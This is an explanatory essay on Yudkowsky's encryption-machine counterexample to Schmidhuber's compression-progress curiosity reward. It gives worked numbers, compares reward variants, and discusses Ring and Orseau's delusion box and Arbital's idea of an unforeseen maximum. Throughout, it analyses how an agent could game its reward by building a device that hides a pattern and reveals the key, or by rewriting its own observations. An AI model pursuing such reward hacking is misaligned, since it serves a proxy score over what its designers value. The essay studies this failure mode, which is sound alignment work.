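# Yudkowsky's encryption counterexample to Schmidhuber's compression-progress reward

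## How Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed making an artificial agent curious by rewarding it whenever it learns to store its past observations in fewer bits. He expected an agent with this goal to do science and make art. During questions after his talk at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the agent would score higher by building a machine that encrypts dull data and later reveals the key. The exchange is now the worked example in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an encyclopedia-style article about goals whose best-scoring option never occurred to the designer.

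Whether the objection succeeds depends on exactly what the agent gets paid for, and explaining that takes a few definitions.

### Terms

A compressor is a program that uses regularities in data to store it in fewer bits, and the code length is the number of bits it needs. For example, a string of a million 1s takes a million bits in raw form, but a very short program that prints "1" a million times reproduces it exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data and then halts, and no compressor can achieve a shorter code length. No general method exists for finding that program, so a real compressor's code length may be well above the limit without anyone knowing.

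*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the main statement of the theory, illustrates this with the digits of π. They look random, and a simple statistical learner can't predict the next one better than chance, yet a very short program computes them all. Code length therefore depends on both the data and the compressor, and the same data can have a shorter code when the compressor improves.

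Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to choose actions that get as much reward as possible. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, like the score in a video game. Intrinsic reward is reward the agent generates for itself, in this case for its own learning. A utility function gives every outcome a number so an agent can rank its options. In Schmidhuber's paper, an agent's utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

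A cipher is a rule for scrambling a message into apparent nonsense, and a key is the secret that lets someone unscramble it. In *Compression and Security*, Tychonievich (2013) turns "Compression" into "Fpqqwnuynrs" by moving each letter forward by the next digit of π. C moves three places to F, o moves one to p, and m four to q. Anyone who knows to subtract those digits can recover the word.

### The four steps

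Schmidhuber's agent starts by storing all its observations, actions and rewards in raw form, because this record is the only basis for what it can know about the world. He argues that this is more feasible than it sounds. A human life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. Half the brain's synapses, at six bits each, could hold a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second, about the rate needed for a movie of reasonable resolution.

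The agent then spends some of its computing time improving its compressor, which might be a neural network that learns to predict parts of the history from other parts. A predictor that gets most of the history right can be used to compress it, because the agent then only has to store the predictor's mistakes.

The third step makes the agent curious by giving it intrinsic reward whenever the compressor improves, in proportion to the number of bits saved.

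In the last step, a separate part of the agent, the controller, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to choose actions that maximise that reward. Schmidhuber wants the controller to observe the compressor's current state, so that it can learn which experiences the compressor is ready to benefit from. This is hard to forecast because the agent has to decide where to direct its effort before learning, but can only measure progress afterwards, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

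The reward for one step of learning is:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here t counts time steps, and h(≤t+1) is the agent's history through step t+1. p(t) is the compressor before the latest round of learning, and p(t+1) is the compressor after it. C(p, h) is the code length of history h under compressor p. The reward r(t+1) is the code length of h(≤t+1) under the old compressor minus its code length under the new one. Schmidhuber calls subtraction the most obvious way to compare the two lengths, and he also describes variants, including one that penalizes the compressor's running time and one that measures information gain.

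The code length must also include the size of the compressor. Otherwise, an agent could copy its whole history into the compressor and report a code length of almost zero. In Schmidhuber's simplest measure, C is the length of a program that reproduces the entire history, so it counts both the laws the agent has learned and the data those laws don't explain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write this as the bits that describe the model plus the bits that encode the data given the model.

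### Falling apples

Schmidhuber uses Newton's law of gravity as an example of a short program that compresses many observations. He gives no figures, but suppose an agent has watched 100 apples fall and recorded 20 heights for each, at 10 bits per height. Because it knows nothing about gravity, it stores all 2,000 readings uncompressed, which takes 20,000 bits.

The agent then learns that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. Say this law takes 500 bits as a program. Each apple's starting height still takes 10 bits, and each of its other 19 readings takes about 2 bits to correct for air resistance and measurement error. The new code length is 500 + 1,000 + 3,800 = 5,300 bits, and the agent earns a reward of 14,700.

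| What happens | Old code length | New code length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns the law after 100 apples | 20,000 | 5,300 | 14,700 |
| It watches 100 more apples and learns nothing | 10,100 | 10,100 | 0 |
| It then learns a 200-bit correction for air resistance, which halves the remaining errors to 1 bit each | 10,100 | 6,500 | 3,600 |
| Alternatively, it learns the original law only after 200 apples | 40,000 | 10,100 | 29,900 |

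The second row shows why Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compressors on the same history. If the agent instead compared its old compressor on the old history (5,300 bits) with its new compressor on the longer one (10,100 bits), it would lose 4,800 points just for watching apples it already understood. Using the same history for both ensures that only learning can change the score.

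The correction for air resistance is analogous to general relativity in Schmidhuber's account. Einstein's theory compactly explained many deviations from Newton's predictions, so it saved bits that Newton's law could not.

The formula also implies the last row, where the agent earns about twice as much reward for finding the same law later, because twice as much unexplained data has accumulated by then. The reward measures bits saved and has no term for how deep or useful the law is.

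### Why the reward is for progress

Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent in proportion to its predictor's errors rather than for compression progress. This relied on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large. As it improved, the errors and the reward would shrink, and the agent would get bored and move on.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, noted that in a partly random world, an agent rewarded for prediction error will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable, where it collects reward forever and learns nothing. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictor's reliability instead. He tested this in a simulated two-dimensional world with 100 states, where only some of the environment's reactions were random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster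 than with random exploration, because the agent soon found the states where it could still learn and concentrated on them. The later compression-progress theory also rewards improvement, but measures it in bits.

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) compares two extreme cases that show the advantage of rewarding compression progress. One agent sits in a dark room, where its observations are all alike, so its history is extremely compressible. If the reward were for short code lengths, this agent would earn close to the maximum. Another agent sits in front of a screen of white noise, where its observations are as unpredictable as possible. If the reward were for prediction error, this agent would never leave.

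Under the formula, both agents soon receive no reward. In the dark room, the compressor learns the pattern almost at once, and then there are no more bits to save. A million bits of white noise take about a million bits to encode, both before and after learning. The formula rewards the agent for data that looks irregular to it now but has a pattern it can learn.

Later researchers call the white-noise trap the "noisy TV" problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and added an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error then took far longer to learn the way to the goal.

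Rewarding improvement helps with noise, but in practice it doesn't fully solve the problem. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared simple forms of the 1990 and 1991 rewards on a grid where half the cells showed fixed patterns and half showed fresh noise on every visit. The final error on the learnable half was 7.11 with the prediction-error reward, 2.94 with the improvement reward, and 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. This is a much weaker result for the improvement reward than the one from 1991, although random movement works well on a grid with no obstacles, and the improvement reward in this test relied on a noisy one-step estimate. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) argues for rewards based on model improvement, but it also treats robust exploration around noise as an open problem. These are difficulties in estimating progress, since an agent that could measure its progress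 exactly would get no reward from pure noise.

### Why Schmidhuber expected science and art

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer to the extent that the observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling. A beautiful thing that the observer has fully understood is therefore boring. Most of what he says about human culture follows from this distinction between beauty and interest.

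The idea applies most directly to science. Physicists choose experiments hoping to find a simple law that shortens the description of what they observe, and Schmidhuber uses the word "discovery" only for an unusually large saving. He thinks scientists are "very much like artists", who also make data with regularities that nobody had noticed. An artist may combine familiar objects so that a description of the whole is shorter than the combined descriptions of its parts. The main difference, he says, is that a scientist states the new regularity formally, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler.

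The same applies to choosing the next song. One the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with completely strange rhythm and tonality sounds like noise. The best choice is a song that surprises the listener but is familiar enough for them to work the surprise out. Schmidhuber uses this to explain why Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its rules.

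Schmidhuber applies the theory to jokes in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. His example is the line that biological organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects another word starting with F, so encoding "mating" takes extra bits. The reader then sees how the word fits with what came before and with what they already knew, which makes the extra bits unnecessary, and Schmidhuber identifies this saving with the fun of the joke.

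Much of this account seems accurate as a description of what being interested feels like, but the support for it in these papers is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and proposes controlled experiments to test whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions are improving fastest. The examples make it plausible that science and art earn this reward. But to predict that an agent maximising the reward would spend its time on them, we also need to show that nothing else available to the agent earns more, and the examples are not evidence of that.

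### What the paper takes for granted

In Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, the agent's total reward combines an external reward with an intrinsic reward for compression progress, for instance by adding them. The external reward might be a penalty for bumping into a wall or a bonus for reaching a goal that a teacher has set. Schmidhuber then concentrates on the case where external reward is zero, because curiosity alone then drives the agent's behavior.

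Schmidhuber thinks curiosity should be built in from the start, because a real agent has limited computing power and may go a long time without external reward. In principle, a sufficiently general learner could find out for itself whether exploring is worthwhile. His argument assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent with its future tasks. In both the 2007 and the 2008 papers, he expressly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and might "kill the cat".

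According to Arbital, Yudkowsky was answering a bolder proposal from Schmidhuber's 2009 talk, that the gain in compression is the best and most moral utility function for an AI. An agent with that utility function would have no external reward to weigh against its curiosity.

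## Yudkowsky's counterexample, a machine that encrypts data and reveals the key

Schmidhuber gave his summit talk on the afternoon of 3 October 2009, in New York's Kaufmann Concert Hall. He called compression progress the algorithmic principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humor. Yudkowsky also spoke at the summit.

### The evidence for the exchange

Yudkowsky has described the exchange twice, on Arbital and in a 2016 talk at Stanford. An abridged transcript of the talk is in *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

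The two accounts describe essentially the same machine but make different claims about it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says it scores much higher than art and science. At Stanford, he called it the maximum of Schmidhuber's utility function. The first claim is enough to refute the prediction that the agent would spend its time on art and science. The second is stronger and needs an argument that covers every option the agent has. Yudkowsky gives no such argument in either account, but one can be derived from Schmidhuber's formula.

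Two other write-ups of the day cover Schmidhuber's talk but don't mention Yudkowsky's question. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called the talk "probably my favorite presentation" and praised its humor, while The New Atlantis (2009) found it lively but "mostly bunk". Jata (2009), in *Singularity Summit*, started a thread where attendees shared their notes, but these cover other talks. Neither of Yudkowsky's accounts includes a reply from Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* doesn't mention the objection either, but it lists three videos of the talk. The longest is 40 minutes, the length of his slot in the program, so it may include the questions.

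The "best and most moral" claim that Arbital attributes to Schmidhuber is the hardest part to confirm. At Stanford, Yudkowsky jokingly called compression progress Schmidhuber's "one true utility function", so treating either phrase as a quotation from Schmidhuber would be a mistake.

Schmidhuber makes no moral claim for the reward in his 2008 paper, which he revised six months before the summit. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems, not just to satisfy their curiosity. In a 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AI. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the view that one simple reward is all an AI needs. But the reply came more than two years after the summit, and people often say bolder things on stage than in print.

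So the only written evidence for the moral claim is Yudkowsky's recollection. This matters for his use of Schmidhuber as an example of an expert who overlooked a better option, but much less for his objection. Schmidhuber's paper also defines "optimal pure curiosity behavior", in which an agent with no external reward always chooses the action that maximises its expected intrinsic reward over the rest of its life. The counterexample applies to that agent whether or not anyone thinks it is moral.

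### How the machine works

The agent first builds a device that picks a random key and keeps it hidden from the agent. The device uses this key to encrypt a long stream of 1s, then shows the agent the result. Many modern ciphers stretch a short key into a very long run of random-looking bits and combine it with the message bit by bit, so the agent cannot distinguish the output from white noise. It finds no regularity and stores the encrypted stream in raw form.

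Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with a short program that prints the right number of 1s and encrypts them under that key. The code length drops sharply, and the agent receives the saved bits as intrinsic reward. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

The encrypted stream resembles the digits of π, but someone might discover the program for π through insight. The best known way to find the key to a good cipher is to try the possible keys one by one. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Schmidhuber's paper uses ten trillion operations per second as an example of an agent's computing power. At that speed, trying every key would take about 10⁶⁴ seconds, even if each operation tested a whole key.

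Every part of this design is necessary. The original stream has to be regular because the key only undoes the encryption. If the machine encrypted noise, the agent would still have noise after decrypting it. A stream of 1s is ideal because almost nothing remains to store after decryption. The 1s have to be encrypted first because an agent that saw them directly would have no further compression to gain, as in the dark room.

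The key has to be short because the agent must store it. A one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, uses a random key as long as the message. If the machine used one, the agent could compute the encrypted stream from the key, but storing the key would take as much space as storing the stream. An agent that had never seen this arrangement could earn some reward once, by noticing that the key and the stream were related. After that, it would already know how to predict the key from the stream, so it would save nothing.

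The key also has to be random and different every time, because an agent that could work out the next key in advance would predict the stream as it arrived. This is presumably why the Arbital version uses an external machine that generates its secrets internally. Even an agent that knows everything else about the machine, including that the message is all 1s, can't compress the stream without the key.

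Finally, the machine has to reveal the key after the data. If the agent had the key first, it could predict the data from the start and would have no compression progress to be rewarded for. Without the key, the data would remain noise to the agent and earn it no reward. The key also has to arrive before the end of the agent's life, because Schmidhuber's utility function only counts reward up to that point.

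### What an hour with the machine earns

Yudkowsky gives no numbers, so this example uses Schmidhuber's estimate of 100,000 bits of sensory input per second, or 3.6 × 10⁸ bits per hour. Suppose the machine fills one hour with encrypted 1s, except for the last 256 bits, which are the key. Suppose also that describing the cipher and the rest of the machine's routine takes 10,000 bits, which the agent only has to store once. The key length and the 10,000 bits are illustrative.

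Another assumption is that the compressor predicts each observation from the ones before it, like the predictors Schmidhuber describes. A key that arrives at the end of the hour therefore can't shorten the earlier data until the agent learns the key by writing it into the predictor. The agent earns the reward for this learning step and has to repeat it for every new key.

The table compares the machine with an ordinary camera feed. Another illustrative assumption is that the agent has already learned to compress ordinary footage to 10% of its raw size.

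| One hour of input | Old code length | New code length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour with the machine | 360,000,000 | 10,256 | 359,989,744 |
| Each later hour with the machine | 360,000,000 | 256 | 359,999,744 |
| Camera feed, if a discovery explains everything in it | 36,000,000 | 0 | 36,000,000 |

After the first hour, the agent earns more than 99.9999% of the bits it receives. No discovery about the camera feed, however deep, can earn more than a tenth of that, because it can't save more bits than the footage still takes up. A real discovery would earn much less, since part of what a camera records is noise that no theory can explain.

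A scientific law can earn a large reward at once by applying to many past hours, but the maximum reward for each hour stays the same, and the agent can save the same bits only once. Over 3 × 10⁹ seconds, Schmidhuber's figure for a human lifetime, the camera could yield at most 3 × 10¹³ bits of reward in total under these assumptions, while the machine would yield almost 3 × 10¹⁴.

The time needed to build the machine hardly changes the comparison. Suppose the agent spends a year building it and earns no reward, when it could have earned the maximum from its camera. The finished machine's reward rate exceeds the camera's by nine-tenths of the raw input rate, so the agent makes up the loss in about 41 days.

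The machine's advantage over ordinary experience is smaller for a young agent. Before the agent has learned to compress ordinary footage, it stores almost everything in raw form, and learning how objects look and move might save 90% of that space. The resulting reward is not far below the machine's. But once the agent has learned these things, it recognises them immediately in new footage, so the reward from ordinary experience dwindles. The machine keeps providing reward because knowing the old keys doesn't help with the next one.

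### Why this is close to the maximum

These figures show that the machine earns more reward than the camera, but something else might earn more than either. To rule that out, we need an upper limit on the reward from any experience. Such a limit follows from Schmidhuber's formula with a little algebra, although neither he nor Yudkowsky derives it in the works discussed here.

Let the arrival cost of an observation be the number of extra bits the current compressor needs to store it when it first comes in:

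a(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t), h(≤t))

In the reward formula, splitting the old code length into what was there before and what has just arrived gives:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t)) + a(t+1) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

The last term is the code length at the end of the step, which is also the first term of the next step, with the opposite sign. When we add up the rewards for a whole life of T steps, these terms cancel, apart from one at each end:

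total reward = C(p(1), h(≤1)) + [a(2) + a(3) + … + a(T)] − C(p(T), h(≤T))

The first term is the code length of the first observation together with the initial compressor, which is small compared with a lifetime of data. Apart from that term, the agent's total reward is the space needed to store its data on arrival, minus the space needed to store the whole history at the end.

We can check this sum with the falling apples. The agent that learned the law after 100 apples used 20,000 bits to store the first 100 and 4,800 bits to store the next 100. After it learned the correction for air resistance, the whole history took 6,500 bits. Its total reward is therefore 20,000 + 4,800 − 6,500 = 18,300, which matches the sum of its two rewards, 14,700 and 3,600. The agent that learned the law only after 200 apples received 29,900, even though it never learned the correction and ended up with a worse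 compressor.

The sum also limits an agent's total reward to the number of raw bits it receives, if we ignore the small first term. A sensible compressor never uses more bits for a new observation than the raw data contains, because it can always store the data raw, and the final code length can't be negative.

To get close to that limit, the agent needs data that looks completely random when it arrives and later turns out to be trivial. Encryption can produce such data because it hides a regularity completely until the key is revealed. White noise looks random but never becomes compressible, while the dark room is trivial from the start. Ordinary experience meets neither condition well, since much of it is predictable on arrival and some of it is never explained. Even the regularities a scientist has yet to discover have usually left some trace in the data, which a good compressor will already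 have used.

This supports the stronger claim that Yudkowsky made at Stanford, with a small correction. The machine falls slightly short of the maximum, because the agent could save a few more bits by using each key for a day instead of an hour. But under the example's assumptions, no other use of the same sensors and lifetime could earn even a millionth more per hour than the machine does once it is running. Any other device whose output looks random until the agent learns a short secret would do about as well.

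The agent could still earn more by getting faster sensors or living longer, since both would increase the number of raw bits it receives. Schmidhuber points out that his utility function already accounts for living longer, because it depends on the agent's expected lifespan and therefore on anything the agent can do to extend it.

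## Which versions of the reward the counterexample defeats

The machine's reward of almost 360 million bits an hour depends on a compressor that can use a new key only after learning it. Schmidhuber's theory allows other compressors and other measures of progress, and some of these give much less reward. The table compares five versions, again assuming an hour of 360 million bits, a 256-bit key and a 10,000-bit description of the machine's routine. None of the works discussed here makes this comparison, so the figures and reasoning are this report's own analysis unless a source is named.

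| How the agent measures progress | Reward for the first hour | Reward for each later hour |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a program that reproduces the history | 359,989,744 | 359,999,744 |
| Program length plus the logarithm of its running time | about 359,989,737 | at least 359,999,737 |
| Code length under a reusable procedure that looks for keys | up to 359,989,744 | 0 |
| Code length under a perfect compressor with unlimited computation | 0 | 0 |
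| Information gain about the key and the machine | at most 10,256 | at most 256 |

### Program length and running time

When the compressor is a program that reproduces the history, the agent writes each new key into it and saves the rest of the hour's bits. Before the machine reveals a key, the agent could also compress the stream with a short program that tries every key until one produces the first few hundred bits, and then prints the rest. But Schmidhuber's agent has to evaluate a compressor on the history before it gets any reward, and evaluating this one could mean trying 10⁷⁷ keys.

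An agent with unlimited computation would finish the search, so the key would be worthless to it. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) makes this point about a very similar counterexample, suggested privately by Steve Rayhawk in 2009. Rayhawk's agent watches a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a random n-bit "seed" into 2n random-looking bits. The agent then looks up the seed and saves about n bits. With unlimited computation, it could instead store a short stretch of the output and search for the seed, so seeing the seed would save it nothing.

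Unlimited computation removes the exploit, but it also removes every other reward, including the one for science, because a compressor that always finds the shortest program can't improve. Schmidhuber explicitly assumes a computable compressor, and his theory is about observers with limited computing power. Looks concedes that these are exactly the agents Rayhawk's example applies to. Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussion, so Schmidhuber probably knew of an objection like this by 2010, but Looks doesn't say in the paper how Schmidhuber answered it.

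Schmidhuber also offers a measure that takes running time into account:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log τ(p, h)

Here l(p) is the length of program p in bits, and τ(p, h) is the time p takes to compute the history h. With logarithms in base 2, shortening p by one bit counts as much as halving its running time.

This hardly affects the machine, because encrypting a stream of 1s is fast once the agent knows the key. Suppose printing a stored bit takes one step and recomputing an encrypted bit takes 100. The hour then takes 3.6 × 10⁸ steps to print and 3.6 × 10¹⁰ to recompute. The base-2 logarithms are about 28 and 35, so the agent loses 7 bits out of 360 million. Even for a lifetime of encrypted data, the time penalty would be only about 55 bits.

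Looks concludes instead that a logarithmic time penalty limits the gain from Rayhawk's seed to about log n bits, because trying every seed takes about n·2ⁿ steps, which adds n + log n bits to the total, while storing the seed takes n. But this seems to leave out the roughly n bits of output that the search program must also store to recognize the right seed. Its total is then 2n + log n bits, about the same as storing the whole output, so learning the seed still saves about n bits.

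Yudkowsky's machine uses a much shorter key, so in theory the search does better. The total would be a little over 500 bits plus the description of the machine, and revealing the key would reduce it by only about 256 bits. The total is this small because the logarithm adds only 256 bits for trying 10⁷⁷ keys. But a real agent can't run that search, so it stores the stream in raw form and collects the full reward when the key arrives.

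### A compressor that looks for keys

Schmidhuber says a compressor may learn to "predict or postdict" parts of the history, where postdicting means working out earlier observations from later ones. This allows a reusable procedure that reads the whole history, finds a revealed key and uses it to encode the stream that came before it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the order of the data matters a great deal to an observer with limited computing power. In one of their examples, the product of two prime numbers is easy to predict if the primes come first, but the primes are hard to work out if the product comes first. The reusable procedure in effect moves the key to the front, where it makes the stream easy to encode.

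The agent can get the usual reward for learning this procedure in the first hour. After that, the code length still falls by almost 360 million bits whenever a key appears, but it falls equally under the old and new compressors because both can use a key. The formula rewards only the difference between their code lengths, which is zero.

The agent could get around this by building a machine that changes its cipher every hour. If each new cipher took 10,000 bits to describe, the agent would earn 359,989,744 bits of reward an hour for learning it. A more general procedure that reads each cipher's description and runs it would stop that too. Hiding the key somewhere in the data wouldn't help the agent much, because at ten trillion operations per second, the procedure could try every 256-bit stretch of the hour's data as a key in less than a second, assuming 10,000 operations per try.

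A compressor that searches for keys makes the exploit harder to repeat but doesn't rule it out, because the agent could keep disguising keys in ways the compressor doesn't yet recognize. To recognize every disguise, the compressor would have to search all short programs, which takes us back to unlimited computation.

### Information gain

A version from 1995 rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs, measured by relative entropy. If p(i) is the predictor's probability for possibility i before the observation and q(i) is its probability after it, the reward in bits is the sum of q(i) log₂(q(i)/p(i)) over all possibilities.

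Suppose the agent thinks all 2²⁵⁶ keys are equally likely. When the machine reveals the key, the agent's probability for the right one rises from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to 1, and the reward is log₂(2²⁵⁶) = 256 bits. This reward doesn't depend on the length of the stream, so it is less than a millionth of the reward for saved bits.

This limit only applies if the agent's probabilities are about keys. A cruder predictor might treat the stream as 360 million separate coin flips. If the reward compared its predictions for the same stream before and after it learned the key, the probability it gave each correct bit would rise from 50% to 100%, and the total would be back to almost 360 million. Designers who choose information gain therefore have to decide what the information should be about.

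The AI researcher Laurent Orseau has proposed theoretical agents that seek knowledge in a similar sense. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no reward from a teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he argued that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put there.

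Orseau's agent would learn at most about 256 bits an hour from the encrypting machine, because it has unlimited computation and could work out each key from the first few hundred bits of the stream. The machine is therefore a weaker counterexample to that argument than it appears, even though the agent builds it to produce secrets it doesn't know. A worse problem, which Orseau acknowledges in the interview, is that the agent may treat noise as information and watch a detuned television forever. White noise would give it up to 360 million bits an hour, so it would have no reason to build the encrypting machine.

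*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), by Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, describes a later agent that does not count noise as information. A randomly chosen key is a kind of noise, so this agent should get almost no reward from the machine once it understands how the machine works. Of the agents discussed so far, it seems the best protected against the counterexample while still having something to learn. But it weighs every computable environment, which no real agent could do.

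### Is the problem embedded agency?

One reader of Yudkowsky's Stanford talk objected that the example shows a failure of embedded agency, not a flaw in the idea of valuing compression. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models cleanly separate an agent from its environment, but a real agent is part of the world it acts on and has to reason about itself as another physical thing. The reader presumably meant that the agent is manipulating its own inputs instead of learning about the world.

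Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a clear case of such manipulation. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, using any program it likes. They then consider what four theoretical agents would do with it:

- The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of half the maximum without the box, it does this at the latest when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
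- The goal-seeking agent makes the box show whatever observations count as reaching its goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for correct predictions, makes the box show something predictable. This is much like choosing to sit in the dark room.
- The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output would teach it less than the world outside.

Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments. They don't consider an agent rewarded for compression progress, but such an agent could turn the box into an encrypting machine. If the agent wrote the key into the program, it would already know the key. However, the box also receives the real observations, so it could take a key from a random physical process, show the agent encrypted 1s and reveal the key later.

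Yudkowsky's counterexample works without a delusion box. His machine is an ordinary object in the outside world, which the agent observes through unaltered sensors, and the agent's memory, compressor and reward calculation all work as designed. An agent cleanly separated from its environment would have the same reason to build the machine, and it would earn the same reward if it found one already built. Solving the problems of embedded agency would therefore not remove the counterexample.

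Another reader replied that the problem is more like wanting gold. More gold would be nice, but turning the whole universe into gold would not. This seems a better diagnosis, and it allows compression to have some value of its own, as the objector's intuition suggests, without being worth maximising.

### Testing progress on data the agent doesn't choose

Another option is to measure the agent's progress on data it can't influence. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, score a learner on a "sealed audit", a fixed set of test data that it can neither choose nor inspect. The reward for each step is the fall in the learner's loss (its prediction error) on this data, and is negative if the loss rises. As in the earlier sum for Schmidhuber's reward, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is the starting loss minus the final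 loss. But no new data enters the test, so the sum has no term for the bits added by arriving data, which were the source of the reward from the encrypting machine. Learning one of the machine's keys would bring no reward, because it doesn't help the agent predict the audit data.

Mittal and Gupta tested the idea on grid puzzles, with 24 families that a model could learn and 8 that were pure noise. Progress measured on data the learner had selected itself overstated its progress on the audit by a factor of about 40. The audit reward performed best of the practical methods, with an accuracy of 0.387 compared with 0.338 for a prediction-error reward, but it was only slightly better than choosing puzzles uniformly at random, which scored 0.376. The audit-rewarded learner still spent 22% of its training on noise, compared with 25% for random choice.

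A sealed audit would stop the encrypting machine, but it gives up much of what Schmidhuber wanted from curiosity. The designers have to decide in advance what is worth predicting, and the total reward is finite. An agent that discovered something important outside the audit would get no reward for it.

### Predicting future progress

Schmidhuber's recent work keeps compression progress as the goal but asks how an agent can predict it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as expected future compression progress. Their paper centers on a system that learns from data it generates itself, and they want a criterion that separates learnable structure from noise and from things the system already knows. The encrypted stream would meet this criterion, since it is new and becomes learnable when the key arrives. Their main text doesn't discuss encryption.

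They combine the agent's compressed history with a new object and ask how short a program for both can get as the permitted running time increases. A sudden drop in length is a breakthrough. Whether past breakthroughs predict future ones depends on what kinds of data the world tends to contain, and they compare three assumptions about this:

- The Length Prior favours short strings. The chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, on a scale that measures time by program complexity.
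- The Algorithmic Prior favours strings that short programs can produce. The chance again falls exponentially, but the agent can expect much more progress. If there are 100 bits of complexity left to explore, their formula gives about 2,500 times as much as under the Length Prior.
- The Speed Prior also penalises long running times. It predicts almost no further progress, because a quick way to compress the data would already have turned up.

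They checked these predictions by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one language. Recent progress did predict further progress, and the Speed Prior's predictions were less pessimistic in practice than in theory.

A revealed key perfectly fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's informal idea of what is most interesting, a new object that allows a shorter description of the agent's history. The machine also produces a breakthrough every hour, so its last success is always recent. But their formal measure counts the encrypted stream as simple even before the key arrives, because a short, fast program for it exists whether or not the agent can find it. They assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to this theoretical limit, which no realistic learner can do on encrypted data.

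Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining structure relative to an observer's computing power. Among programs that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", and the expected number of encoding bits is the data's time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness.

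The output of a secure pseudorandom generator provably has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity (learnable structure) for any observer limited to polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation. This is true even though a short seed determines the whole output. For such an observer, the encrypted stream should therefore count as nearly 360 million bits of randomness with almost no structure.

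Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data. As a reward for a curious agent, it would do well against Yudkowsky's machine. The agent might earn about 10,000 bits once for learning the machine's routine, but it would earn nothing for the keys, which would count as randomness.

An agent rewarded for epiplexity might still find other dull machines to watch. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple rule. One rule produced little of interest and another produced only apparent randomness, but with a third, rule 54, the models kept learning more structure the longer they trained. An agent seeking the most structure might prefer watching rule 54 to studying physics.

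## Why the designer misses the highest-scoring option

Schmidhuber compared science and art with dark rooms, white noise and songs the listener has heard too often, and among those options science and art do come out best. Arbital's definition of an unforeseen maximum is about the difference between the options a designer thinks of and the options an agent has. A version of the article on LessWrong states it in three lines:

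argmax over π in Π_N of E[U | π] = π₁

argmax over π in Π_M of E[U | π] = π₀

E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

Here π is a policy, or way of behaving, and E[U | π] is the agent's expected score on U when it follows π. "Argmax" gives the policy with the highest expected score, and ≪ means "far less than".

| Symbol | Meaning | In Schmidhuber's case |
|---|---|---|
| U | The goal given to the agent | Total compression progress |
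| V | What the designer values | Understanding the universe, making beautiful things |
| Π_N | Policies the designer considers | Sitting in the dark, watching noise, doing experiments, making art |
| Π_M | Policies open to the agent | All of these, plus building devices |
| π₁ | The best policy for U in Π_N | Science and art |
| π₀ | The best policy for U in Π_M | The encrypting machine |

The second line is stricter than it needs to be, since Arbital's wording in prose only requires π₀ to score higher than π₁.

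### Why Schmidhuber might have missed it

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* cites Schmidhuber's proposal as an example and suggests several psychological explanations. One is that people only search among options they would accept themselves, so someone with a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite. People may also skip options that are merely strange. Or they may treat the AI like a boss they want a raise from, and look for reasons why the policy they already like serves the AI's goal.

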